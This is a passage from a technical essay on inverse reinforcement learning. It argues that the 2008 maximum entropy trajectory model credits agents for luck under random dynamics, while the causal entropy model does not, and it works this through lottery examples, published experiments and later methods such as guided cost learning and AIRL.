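The causal model also regains the worst-case guarantee that the 2008 method lacks. Suppose a forecaster knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's average feature totals but not her policy, and has to give a probability for each action just before the demonstrator takes it. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the causal model's forecasts have the smallest worst-case log loss.

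The reason is simple when features depend on states and actions. Along any trajectory, the sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ) equals the total reward minus V(s₀) minus luck. The forecaster's expected loss is therefore V(s₀), minus the demonstrator's average reward, plus her average luck. Feature matching fixes the average reward, and luck averages to zero under the true dynamics, so every demonstrator who fits the data gives the forecaster the same expected loss. One of those demonstrators follows the causal model's policy, and any other forecast has a higher expected loss against her.

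The argument fails for Algorithm 1's policy, whose luck term compares the next state's value with the certainty equivalent instead of the average. The term therefore doesn't cancel, and the loss depends on how many gambles the demonstrator takes.

### One objective with two sets of candidates

Snoswell and colleagues give probably the clearest way to compare the two models, although they meant it as a defence of the older one. Let q(τ) be the product of the transition probabilities along a trajectory. Among all distributions that match the demonstrated features, they choose the distribution p that minimises the divergence KL(p‖q). Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(τ) = log q(τ) + θ·f(τ) + constant, which is Equation 4. The derivation is exact, and it doesn't need the outcome samples or the constant partition function of the 2008 paper.

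Now add one constraint, that p must be something an agent could produce in the real environment. Then p(τ) is q(τ) times the product of the action probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel in the logarithm, and what remains is

KL(p‖q) = E[ Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] = −H(A‖S)

Minimising the divergence is now the same as maximising causal entropy, so the solution is the causal model. The two methods have the same objective and matching constraint, and differ only in whether the candidates include distributions that give outcomes the wrong probabilities.

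The unstated constraint is also why Ziebart and colleagues, who posed nearly the same problem in their 2009 follow-up, printed a different solution from Snoswell and colleagues. The 2009 recursion also lacks a logarithm. For a state with one available action and no reward, it gives a partition function of exp(Z(s')), where s' is the next state. Starting from Z = 1 at the end, three such steps give 2.7, then 15.2, then 3.8 million. The correct value is 1 at every step, because there is only one possible trajectory and its reward is zero. Replacing Z(s') with log Z(s') in the exponent gives this value.

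### Does Equation 4 agree best with the dynamics?

Snoswell and colleagues conclude that, among the models that match the features, the trajectory model "best agrees with the transition dynamics". We can test this on the lottery. Suppose the payout (1, 5 or 0) is the only feature, so the analyst has a single weight to estimate, and its true value is 1. The player gambles on 37.8 per cent of plays and receives an average payout of 0.811, which both models have to match.

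| | Equation 4 | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Plays on which she gambles | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Gambles that she wins | 12.4% | 10% |
| Entropy of her choices | 0.693 | 0.663 |
| Divergence of the outcome odds | 0.001 | 0 |
| Total divergence from q | −0.692 | −0.663 |
| Estimated weight | 0.05 | 1 |

(The totals are negative because q adds up to 2 here, one for each action, so it is not a proper probability distribution.)

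Equation 4 does have the lower total, as it must, since it is the best of a larger set of candidates. But the total has two parts. For any distribution over trajectories,

KL(p‖q) = expected divergence of the outcome odds − causal entropy

Only the first part measures agreement with the dynamics. The causal model matches them exactly, whereas Equation 4 raises the chance of winning from 10 to 12.4 per cent, at a penalty of 0.001. This lets Equation 4 match the average payout with nearly 50/50 choices, which adds 0.030 to the entropy. The claim is therefore true of the whole objective but false of the transition dynamics, and the small gain leaves the estimated weight at a twentieth of its true value.

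Snoswell and colleagues also interpret Equation 4 as a policy that may change over time. The lottery has only one decision, so a change in policy over time can't explain the extra wins. Equation 4 specifies the odds as well as the choices, whereas a policy can specify only the choices.

### The closest achievable policy

Researchers who treat control as statistical inference also reach the causal model. They start with Equation 4, which they interpret as the distribution of trajectories given that every step was optimal. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), a paper on learning from examples of success, describes the next states in that distribution as if they would "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. Like Levine, it fixes this problem by approximating Equation 4 with the distribution that some policy would produce under the true dynamics.

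The divergence from the policy's trajectories to those of Equation 4 measures how close the two are. It equals log Z minus the policy's score, which is again expected reward plus causal entropy. The causal model's policy is therefore the closest. In the lottery, its distance is 2.92 − 1.47 = 1.44, the difference between the two models' values for the starting state. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the smallest distance is zero when the system is deterministic.

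The closest policy to Equation 4 depends on the direction of the divergence. The divergence from Equation 4 to the policy penalises a policy for giving little probability to trajectories that Equation 4 makes common. Winning the lottery is one of these, so the closest policy by this measure gambles on 85 per cent of plays, even though it loses nine gambles in ten. This is exactly Algorithm 1's policy. Both it and the causal policy approximate a distribution that no policy can produce, but only the causal policy values a gamble by its average outcome.

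### A separate error: paying for noise

A second mistake often gets mixed up with the first. A modeller can hold the dynamics at their true values and still maximise the wrong entropy. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the entropy of the transitions, so if the modeller maximises it, each action's value gains a bonus for the unpredictability of its result:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + H(P(·|s,a)) + Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s')

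This bonus raised the lottery player's rate of gambling to 46 per cent, though she still wins only a tenth of her gambles.

The two mistakes are independent, so there are four combinations. The table shows how often the player gambles in each, with the rewards known.

| Added to the expected reward | Outcome odds free | Outcome odds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the whole trajectory | 98.2% | 45.6% |
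| Minus the divergence from q | 85.3% (Equation 4) | 37.8% (causal model) |

The figure of 98.2 per cent belongs to the formula that leaves out the transition probabilities altogether.

Three cases show how the two errors differ. If a coin toss decides between two prizes that are both worth 1, the noise bonus makes the toss twice as likely as a sure payment of 1, while Equation 4 treats them as equal. If a free ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 20, its result is almost certain, so the bonus is negligible and the player is practically indifferent to taking it, but Equation 4 predicts that she wins nearly every time. On the risky shortcut with its penalty of 100, the bonus only doubles a probability of around one in 10²², whereas Equation 4 predicts the shortcut on a third of trips. The noise bonus can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, but the error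 in Equation 4 has no such limit because it grows with the difference in value between outcomes.

Osa and colleagues mention both errors. They correctly describe the bias of the trajectory model as an extra log-probability term in its reward. But they also say that the causal model removes a "bonus entropy" that would draw an agent towards noisy parts of the environment, and Equation 4 has no such bonus. Someone who relied on this second explanation might think that subtracting the transition entropy is enough. After that subtraction, with the odds left free, the player would win every gamble and would still gamble on 98.2 per cent of plays.

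The causal model still adds a bonus when the agent has more options to choose from. Suppose the lottery's winner can pick her prize in any of ten colours and doesn't care which. The ten equal options add log 10 = 2.30 to the value of winning, so the gamble is now worth 0.73 and the predicted rate of gambling rises from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent. This is the near-duplicate problem of exponential choice, and correcting how the model handles random outcomes doesn't remove it.

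### When every outcome is certain

If each action has only one possible result, the average over next states and the log term both equal V(s'), so the two recursions are identical. The sets of candidate distributions are also the same, because no distribution can change outcome probabilities that are all 0 or 1. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the 2008 and 2010 models as the same in deterministic environments.

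This agreement also requires a fixed starting state, since the trajectory model would change the probabilities of random starting states as it does those of other random outcomes. With discounting, Gleave and Toyer prove the match only for a "discounted likelihood", in which the probability of an action t steps ahead is raised to the power γᵗ. The actual probabilities of trajectories can differ. For example, three paths might all have zero reward, with two sharing their first step. The trajectory formula gives each path a probability of one third. With a discount factor of 0.5, the causal model halves the value of the choice at the fork, because it lies one step ahead, and gives the separate path 41 per cent and the other two 29 per cent each.

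The two models also differ when the horizon is infinite. Anahtarci and colleagues explain that the classical maximum entropy approach generally fails in this case because the distribution over whole trajectories is ill-defined, while a discounted causal entropy still makes sense.

### What the correction still needs

The optimisation problem takes the dynamics as given, so the analyst has to know them. Osa and colleagues note that the dynamics are unknown in many robotic applications. Even when the true odds are known, they are not always the right ones to use, because people act on the odds they believe. If the lottery player thinks she wins one gamble in five, she values the gamble at 1 and takes it half the time. An analyst who applies the causal model with the true odds of one in ten then estimates the prize at 10, twice its real value.

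The demonstrated feature totals must also be achievable, and luck can prevent that. Suppose the player gambles on 38 of 100 plays and wins six times. To match six wins at the true odds, the model must predict 60 gambles, which implies a prize of 14.1. If she wins none, no finite prize fits. The remedy is to credit each of the 38 gambles with its average result, 0.1 wins. The total is then 3.8 wins, which implies a prize of 5.1. Ziebart and colleagues observe that the totals are achievable when both sides of the constraint use the same dynamics. For small samples, they suggest regularisation, which lets the model's totals differ slightly from the demonstrated ones. Gleave and Toyer warn that matching recorded totals is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the actions only if the recorded outcomes follow the true odds.

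Finally, the plain average in the recursion assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator. A player who knows the odds but has the exponential taste for gambles assumed by Algorithm 1 would take the lottery on 85 per cent of plays when the prize is 5. The causal model, fitted to her choices, estimates the prize at 27.6. If the player were risk-averse, the model would underestimate the prize.

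## What have experiments measured?

Experiments favour the causal model, but there are very few of them. Only two seem to have compared it directly with the trajectory model for learning rewards when outcomes are random, and both used simulated agents. One compared the models' predictions in a pursuit game, but the models were also trained differently. The other used the risky shortcut, and its models differed mainly in how they handled chance. Other experiments compare ways of fitting a single model or change several things at once.

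### Pursuit on a small grid

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues simulated a game in which three agents move around a four-by-four grid. Each agent has a mobility between 0.2 and 1, which is the probability that an attempted move succeeds. It also has a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others, so it chases agents it likes and avoids those it dislikes. The game continues after one agent catches another, so an evader may help its pursuer corner a second evader that the pursuer likes better.

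The researchers drew six sets of mobilities and utilities at random. For each set, they computed optimal policies for several planning horizons and made the agents less predictable by drawing the horizon at random. They generated five trajectories for training and one for testing, each 40 time steps long. The models were given the mobilities and predicted the agents' actions.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with a version of the trajectory model that sums over future states and has the same action values as Algorithm 1's backward sweep. They scored both by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actions the agents take. They report that the causal model "consistently outperforms" the other across the three agents and six settings, and they attribute this to the penalty for overriding the true odds.

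A single move shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent has a mobility of 0.2, so a move succeeds with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. If a neighbouring square is worth G more than the present one, the causal model gives a move there a weight of exp(0.2 · G), and the trajectory model gives it 0.2 · exp(G) + 0.8. If the square is worth 2 less (G = −2), the weights are 0.67 and 0.83. The trajectory model's weight never falls below 0.8, however bad the square is, so the model underestimates how firmly a slow agent avoids its pursuer.

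Still, the game only weakly tests attitudes to risk, because it offers no choice between a certain reward and a gamble. An agent's moves succeed with the same probability in every direction, so both models rank the directions in the same order for given values of the squares. Only the other agents' moves make some directions riskier than others.

The researchers also trained the two models differently. They fitted the trajectory model by maximising the likelihood of the data. They fitted the causal model one agent at a time, holding the other agents' estimated policies fixed and matching the feature totals expected from each agent's recorded actions. The paper does not break down the results by mobility, so it is unclear whether the causal model's lead grew as outcomes became more random. It also does not compare the estimated utilities with the true ones, even though the researchers had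 generated the true ones themselves.

The paper's other two experiments did not include the 2008 model. In one, the causal model learned to hover a simulated helicopter from five imperfect flights and was compared with an earlier method that searches for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal. In the other, the causal model predicted a mechanic's tests and repairs better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

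### The RiskyPath test

In Freire and colleagues' RiskyPath test, both maximum entropy methods learned from demonstrations by an optimal expert, which always takes the sure route rather than the shortcut. The researchers ran each algorithm in the test 15 times with different random seeds, for 500,000 time steps per run. They then calculated the exact average return of the learned policy, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

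Freire and colleagues report that the maximum entropy method performed poorly, as they had expected, and the causal method performed well. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state, avoided the problem, as did two adversarial methods. Freire and colleagues say this is because the other algorithms look at single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. That explanation does not fit one of those algorithms, a preference-learning method. It learned from comparisons between segments of trajectories, judged by the true reward, rather than from the expert's demonstrations.

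Returns in this task depend mostly on the disaster, so a policy's score is close to 1 − 2q, where q is the share of trips on which it takes the shortcut. A policy that takes the shortcut on more than half of its trips scores worse than a random policy.

This is the best available test of the bias. Both implementations came from the same software library, and the researchers kept most settings at their defaults. The expert never gambles, so the demonstrations contain no luck and unusual data can't explain the difference. It most likely comes from the models' different assumptions about an action the expert avoids. The expert followed the same route in every run, so the 15 runs are not 15 independent pieces of evidence.

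A short calculation reproduces the failure. In a five-step episode, the expert visits the start once, the middle state once and the goal three times. Suppose the analyst estimates one reward for each state. Algorithm 1 raises a state's reward if the expert visits it more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the expert visits it less often. The disaster state's reward falls without limit, but this barely affects the trajectory model's agent, which assumes it will reach the goal.

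The outcome then depends on how much more the goal is worth than the middle state. The expert visits the goal two more times than the middle state. Shortcut trips average the same difference, because the agent visits the goal four times if the shortcut succeeds and never if it fails. The difference is smaller on trips where the agent waits in the middle state. As long as the model predicts any waiting, each update therefore raises the goal's reward relative to the middle state's. This makes reaching the goal early more attractive, so the shortcut rate climbs slowly towards 100 per cent, although the expert never took the shortcut.

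Maximising the exact likelihood of Equation 4 does somewhat better, reaching a shortcut rate of 41 per cent, which gives a score of 0.18. In the causal model, a lower reward for the disaster makes the shortcut less attractive, so continued fitting brings the policy arbitrarily close to the expert's.

The failure depends on estimating rewards for states only. If each action had its own reward, the trajectory model could match the expert by giving the shortcut a low reward, and it would pass the test. Freire and colleagues imply in their main text that both maximum entropy methods used rewards for state-action pairs, but in their appendix they describe the rewards as state-only. The appendix's description fits the poor result better.

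The score also measures the learned policy, not the learned reward. In the calculation, an ordinary planner given the trajectory model's rewards and the true odds would take the sure route, because the disaster's reward is so low. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the trajectory model's policy takes bad risks, but it does not test whether the estimated rewards would mislead a different planner.

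### Exact and approximate fitting

Snoswell and colleagues compared the exact likelihood of Equation 4 with Algorithm 1 but did not run the causal model. Their experiments test how to compute the trajectory model, and a method can do well on them while still treating random outcomes as if the agent had chosen them.

On FrozenLake, the average loss over 50 repeats was 55 for the exact method and 634 for Algorithm 1. Ziebart and co-authors' 2010 revision of Algorithm 1 did little better, with a loss of 597. The log-likelihoods were −133 for the exact method, −336 for Algorithm 1 and −365 for the revised version. The exact method is bound to do well on log-likelihood, since that is the quantity it maximises.

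The losses are harder to interpret. Snoswell and colleagues define the loss as the lost value summed over all 16 squares. In the standard version of the game, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so this sum could not exceed 16. The reported figures must therefore use a different scale or different rewards. Algorithm 1's loss also showed no variation, to one decimal place, across the 50 repeats, although each repeat had new demonstrations. This suggests that the fit failed in the same way every time, which is a different problem from a moderate bias in the estimated rewards.

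Their experiment with real drivers is another reason for caution. It used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments where a given turn always has the same result. The exact method predicted routes best. Algorithm 1 and a model with random weights both did far worse than always choosing the shortest path.

Random transitions can't explain that gap, because every turn in the network has only one possible result. Algorithm 1's gradient should therefore be exact, apart from the effects of random starting points and differing trip lengths, so the cause must be one of these or the implementation. Differences in length or implementation could also account for part of the gap on FrozenLake.

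### Learning constraints from noisy behaviour

Several experiments have used causal entropy to estimate constraints instead of rewards. The analyst knows the agent's goal but not which states it has to avoid. If demonstrators could save time by crossing a square but never do, the square is probably off limits. Chance complicates this inference, because an agent may slip onto a forbidden square, or keep well away from it to avoid slipping. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents causal entropy as an effective way to extend maximum entropy constraint learning to random environments.

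*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) tested constraint inference on a grid where an agent could move in eight directions. Each move had a 0.1 probability of going in one of the other seven directions instead. The rules forbade any action with more than a 25 per cent chance of landing on a prohibited square. The researchers simulated 100 demonstrations, and the algorithm added one constraint at a time, choosing whichever made the demonstrations most probable.

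The first three constraints raised the likelihood sharply. McPherson and colleagues write that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step. According to the caption to their results, however, the sixth step chose a wrong constraint on the edge of the area that the demonstrators had visited, and missed true ones outside it. The demonstrators chose their actions the way the algorithm assumes. Since the researchers did not run a version without causal entropy, the experiment shows that the approach can work but not how much causal entropy contributes.

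*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a test with varying amounts of noise. Its agent crosses a grid to a goal, losing 1 point of reward for each step and avoiding forbidden squares. With a set probability, the environment ignores the agent's action and moves it to a random neighbouring square. The researchers raised this probability from zero to 40 per cent or more and averaged the results over five random seeds.

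As the noise increased, the causal method earned slightly less reward and broke the constraints slightly more often. Two methods based on ordinary entropy worked at low noise but failed as it rose. The theory predicts this pattern, but a method that does not use maximum entropy also deteriorated. That method samples alternative trajectories and infers the constraints from those that the expert avoided. It recovered the constraints perfectly without noise but became unreliable when noise was added.

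The causal method also differs from the methods it was compared with in its settings and in how it represents and enforces constraints. In the grid, for example, the policy's learning rate was ten times lower for the causal method than for one of the ordinary-entropy methods. Baert and colleagues also tested five simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, and their method earned more reward with fewer violations on three of them. Rawat and Rust note that the two kinds of entropy are the same when transitions are deterministic, so the advantage on the robots must have another source. That source may also contribute to the results on the noisy grid.

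Even the part that comes from entropy may have a cause other than the model treating random outcomes as choices. Baert and colleagues attribute it to the bonus that ordinary entropy gives to actions with unpredictable results, which is a separate error from the tilted dynamics of Equation 4. But they gave entropy a weight of only 0.00001 in the grid, against a penalty of 1 per step, so the bonus would be negligible.

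Noise does not always harm methods based on ordinary entropy. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added Gaussian noise to the movements of simulated robots. The constraint learners generally tolerated noise up to a scale of about 0.1. Moderate noise helped two of them, including one based on maximum entropy, by leading them to infer stricter constraints and so commit fewer violations. This noise pushes a robot only slightly off course, unlike the randomness in RiskyPath, where a failed shortcut leads straight to disaster.

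### Recent comparisons

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted both reward-learning models to the same demonstrators while varying only the randomness of the environment. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) proposes a causal-entropy method for random environments, but it also adds a learned model of the dynamics and a new form of reward.

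A software benchmark from June 2026 shows why such a comparison would need a baseline without noise. econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026) runs both methods on an eight-by-eight grid where moves are deterministic. Each of three replications used 500 trajectories of 20 steps. The benchmark measures the distance between the estimated and true policies, where 0 means that they are identical. The older maximum entropy method came closer to the true policy, scoring 0.26 against 0.36 for the causal method. Neither method converged in any replication. The bias can't explain the gap, because the grid has no random outcomes. The gap more probably reflects unfinished fitting and differences between the two implementations.

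## Which later methods keep the same assumption?

Calculating a partition function exactly is practical only for small problems with known dynamics, so later methods use sampled trajectories, often with a neural network as the reward function. A method keeps the 2008 assumption about luck if it exponentiates the reward of a whole trajectory before averaging over random outcomes. It avoids the assumption if it averages over outcomes first or compares only how often agents choose each action.

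### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. They start from a reference distribution Q, the trajectories that some baseline policy would produce in the real environment. Among the distributions that match the demonstrated feature totals to within a small tolerance, they choose the one closest to Q:

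P(τ) = Q(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

Snoswell and colleagues point out that this is the trajectory model with a different reference distribution. The two models are the same when all trajectories have equal length and the baseline policy picks actions uniformly at random.

To estimate the feature totals under P, Boularias and co-authors run any convenient policy π and give each trajectory a weight, a technique called importance sampling. The weight is the trajectory's probability under P divided by its probability under π, apart from a constant. Both probabilities contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel:

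weight(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) · U(τ) / π(τ)

U(τ) is the product of the action probabilities under the baseline policy, and π(τ) is the same product under the sampling policy. The method doesn't require the transition probabilities, but the weight still contains the exponential of a reward that depends on random outcomes.

In the lottery with a safe payment of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 5, suppose that the baseline and sampling policies both choose by tossing a coin, and that 20 sampled plays turn out exactly as expected:

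| | Safe payment | Gamble, wins | Gamble, loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays in the sample | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Weight of each play | 2.72 | 148.41 | 1 |
| Share of the total weight | 14.7% | 80.4% | 4.9% |
| Share under the causal model | 62.2% | 3.8% | 34.0% |

One lucky play out of 20 gets four fifths of the weight, and the shares match Equation 4 exactly. The causal model would give a gamble the same weight whether it won or lost. The reward of a single play isn't enough to calculate that weight, because the weight depends on the average over all the gamble's possible outcomes.

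Small samples make the estimate erratic. Ten gambles produce no win about 35 per cent of the time, and the predicted rate of gambling then falls from 85 to 27 per cent. If they produce two wins, the rate rises to 92 per cent. Sampling can also hide the bias when the lucky outcome is very rare. For example, a sample of 1,000 of the free one-in-a-million tickets would almost certainly contain no win to give extra weight to.

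Boularias and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments with random outcomes, using ten demonstrations in each. On a racetrack, attempts to change speed succeeded 90 per cent of the time when the car was slow and 20 per cent when it was fast. Both their method and a version of the 2008 method with estimated dynamics produced nearly optimal driving. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time, their method learned a reward similar to the true one, while the 2008 method's policy earned an average reward of zero. They blame the estimated dynamics for that failure.

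We can learn little about luck from these results, because both methods treat it the same way. The researchers also judged each learned reward by planning with the true transition probabilities. In this test, a reward that gives the finish line the wrong value can still lead to the best driving, as long as the finish line remains worth reaching.

A modified form of the estimator is still in use. In 2021, Snoswell and colleagues proposed replacing the baseline probabilities with 1, which gives a sampling method for Equation 4 itself. They warn that this method may favour short demonstrations, whose weights are larger.

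### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) extended the approach to neural networks and real robots. It improves the sampling policy during fitting, so that the policy produces more of the trajectories that the current reward favours. One robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack.

These methods make a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, with no transition probabilities. They weight each sampled trajectory by that exponential divided by q(τ), the trajectory's probability under the sampler. If q(τ) includes the odds of the outcomes, they predict that the lottery player gambles on 98.2 per cent of plays, as the formula for deterministic worlds does.

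*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges in a footnote that the formula assumes deterministic transitions. It adds that the analysis stays largely the same with random transitions, because their probabilities do not depend on the reward and so cancel in all likelihood ratios. They do cancel, but this leaves exp(R(τ))/π(τ), the weight that leads to Equation 4.

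Improving the sampler does not remove the bias. Suppose the sampler has already learned the causal model's policy for the current reward. Without discounting, the logarithms of its action probabilities add up to R(τ) − V(s₀) − luck, where luck is measured against the average outcome, so the weight is

exp(R(τ)) / π(τ) = exp(V(s₀)) · exp(luck)

In a deterministic world, luck is zero and all trajectories have equal weight. In the lottery, a win counts 90 times as much as a safe payment, and a loss counts only 0.6 times as much. Weighting the sampler's trajectories equally would produce the correct gradient for the causal model.

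The method returns both a reward and a policy, and the two may rest on different assumptions. Gleave and Toyer describe the sampler as maximising expected reward plus entropy. If that entropy covers only the choice of actions, the sampler values gambles at their true odds, while the weights treat random outcomes as if they were chosen. If the prize is the only unknown and the method has unlimited samples, it estimates the prize at 0.35 instead of 5, matching the exact-likelihood estimate. A sampler trained on this reward gambles on 27.6 per cent of plays, while the demonstrator gambles on 37.8 per cent.

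A reward that depends on the action can hide the mismatch. The method can then give gambling a reward of 0.5, whatever the outcome, and the sampler matches the demonstrator exactly. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's cost functions depend on the action, which may help explain why nobody seems to have reported the problem in robotics, where the outcomes of a movement are also usually fairly predictable.

Standard accounts of the field still include guided cost learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it with the 2008 model and describes it as effective in robotics. Gleave and Toyer also teach it, but state that its foundation is sound only when dynamics are deterministic.

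### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced whole trajectories with single steps. Their method, usually called AIRL, trains two models against each other. A policy tries to imitate the demonstrator, and a classifier called the discriminator tries to tell their actions apart. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

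D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned function and π is the imitating policy. When the imitation is perfect, the best the discriminator can do is answer ½ every time, so exp(f(s,a)) must equal π(a|s). The function f is then the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy.

This argument holds whether the environment is random or deterministic. The demonstrator and a perfect imitator face the same transition probabilities, so outcomes do not help the discriminator distinguish them.

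Fu and co-authors moved to single steps because estimates based on whole trajectories varied too much, a reason unrelated to luck. Although they say they work within the causal framework, their derivation still writes the likelihood as the transition probabilities times the exponential of the reward (Equation 4). *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats both the formula and the attribution to the causal framework. The justification for AIRL therefore still contains the assumption, but the algorithm has no step that gives extra weight to lucky trajectories.

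Because a log-policy reward can fail once the dynamics change, AIRL has a second form, which tries to separate the reward from the effects of the environment:

f(s,s') = g(s) + γ·h(s') − h(s)

Here g is meant to recover the reward and h the value of a state. Fu and colleagues prove that they do, up to constants, if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states meet a condition on how they connect. When outcomes are random, they describe f as a single-sample estimate of an action's advantage.

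In the lottery, f must have the same value after a win as after a loss at the optimum, because both followed the same choice. The formula allows this only if h has the same value for both outcomes. Without discounting, g then wrongly assigns them the same reward, which is 0.5 if the safe payment is 1. If the player could choose the outcome directly, the same calculation would correctly value winning at 4 more than the safe payment.

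Gleave and Toyer also point out that two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities. No function of only the current and next states can then equal the advantage of both actions, so the formula for f can't fit the demonstrator.

Fu and co-authors also state a more general theorem that is not restricted to deterministic dynamics. Under this theorem, any state-only reward that explains the behaviour is correct up to a constant, provided the states are suitably connected. This claim is too strong. Suppose the lottery repeats, and after each payment a coin toss decides whether the player returns to the start or collects the same payment again. The states then meet the connection condition, but rewards of 5 for winning and 0 for losing still produce the same behaviour as 0.5 for both.

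AIRL can still succeed outside its guarantee. Fu and co-authors tested it in an environment with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and the recovered reward led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, it led to behaviour little better than random after the change. The true reward may have been recoverable because the demonstrator chose among four actions in every state, which allows up to 48 comparisons between gambles, whereas the lottery allows only one.

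### Averaging over the next state

Zhan and co-authors, whose *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* appeared in conference proceedings in June 2026, change the part of AIRL that depends on a single outcome. They learn a model of the dynamics and use it to average over next states:

f(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ P̂(s'|s,a) · h(s') − h(s)

P̂ is the learned estimate of the transition probabilities. The average now comes before the exponential, which is the same change that turned the 2008 recursion into the causal one. In the lottery, h can equal the true values, 5 for winning and 0 for losing, because only their average of 0.5 enters f. But h can equally well be 0.5 for both, so averaging doesn't determine the true values.

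Zhan and colleagues tested the new method on five simulated robots, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 at each step. They compared it with AIRL and two other adversarial methods, using 10, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations. All the methods got a perfect score on the easiest robot. The new method had the highest average score in ten of the other 12 comparisons. With ten demonstrations on a walking robot, for example, it scored 2,509, compared with 1,170 for AIRL and 3,109 for the expert.

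The method also did better than a version of AIRL on two Atari games in which the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action. In Space Invaders, it scored 323, compared with 148 for AIRL and about 446 for the expert. In BattleZone, it scored 14,400, compared with 1,200 for AIRL and about 22,300 for the expert.

Better treatment of random outcomes can't fully explain the new method's advantage over AIRL. The new method also beat AIRL on several robots without noise, scoring 6,510 against 3,238 on a running robot called HalfCheetah. It uses its model of the dynamics to generate extra training data, and the researchers found that this contributed much of its efficiency. The noise is also symmetrical and never creates a choice between a safe reward and a gamble. A fairer test would give AIRL the same extra data and vary only the averaging.

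The paper's theoretical guarantee is weak in practice. It bounds the error in the reward by the error in the learned dynamics, multiplied by the largest reward, the number of states and γ/(1−γ). With 16 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent error in the dynamics, the bound on the reward error is almost 16 times the largest possible reward.

### The name, the formula and the code

The name "maximum entropy" does not show which model a paper uses. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) combines the method with neural networks. It cites the 2008 paper for its model and prints that paper's formula for deterministic worlds. But its algorithm uses the causal recursion, adapted from a 2012 paper on predicting human activity, so it does not treat random outcomes as choices.

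*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the causal recursion as the way to satisfy the exponential formula over trajectories, but this is correct only for deterministic dynamics. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses the name "MaxEnt-IRL" for the causal model, in which an agent maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its action choices.

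A reader can tell which model a program uses by checking whether its backward sweep averages the values of the next states, as in the causal model, or the exponentials of those values, as in the 2008 model.

Equation 4 is also still taught in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, which grew out of a Stanford course. This matters most to a student who later applies the formula to a robot whose actions often fail.

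The 2008 algorithm has also persisted in software. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed online implementations in 2021 and found that most followed the published approximate algorithms. Their own open-source code computes Equation 4 exactly, but this doesn't remove the bias. The review is five years old, so current libraries may differ.

### Preferences and target returns

Knox and co-authors pointed out that a model of how people compare two stretches of behaviour can give credit for luck if it adds up the rewards in each. In the lottery, such a model predicts that people prefer the gamble to the safe payment 98 per cent of the time when the gamble wins, but only 27 per cent when it loses.

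Adding up rewards is reasonable if people are judging results, and the analyst can then recover the true rewards. If they are judging decisions instead, a regret-based model fits better. It measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available, so in the lottery it gives 38 per cent whether the gamble won or lost. Unlike adding up rewards, it needs an estimate of how well each choice would turn out on average.

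Some methods make the same mistake without inferring a reward. A Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns from recorded behaviour to predict the next action, given the total reward that followed. To use it, an operator asks for a high total and carries out the predicted actions. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this fails when outcomes are random, however much data the network has. In the lottery, every recorded play that earned 5 was a gamble, so a network asked for a total of 5 would always gamble and would earn 0.5 on average.

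Their example has a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but has an average payoff of −2.5. If the recorded agent chose the three actions equally often, a third of the plays that earned 1 came from that gamble. A network conditioned on a payoff of 1 therefore chooses that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy reliably reaches a target only if knowing that the target was reached would not change the probability of any transition. Total reward usually does not meet this condition, because a high total is evidence that the transitions were lucky. For the same reason, conditioning on success shifts the transition probabilities in Levine's account of Equation 4.

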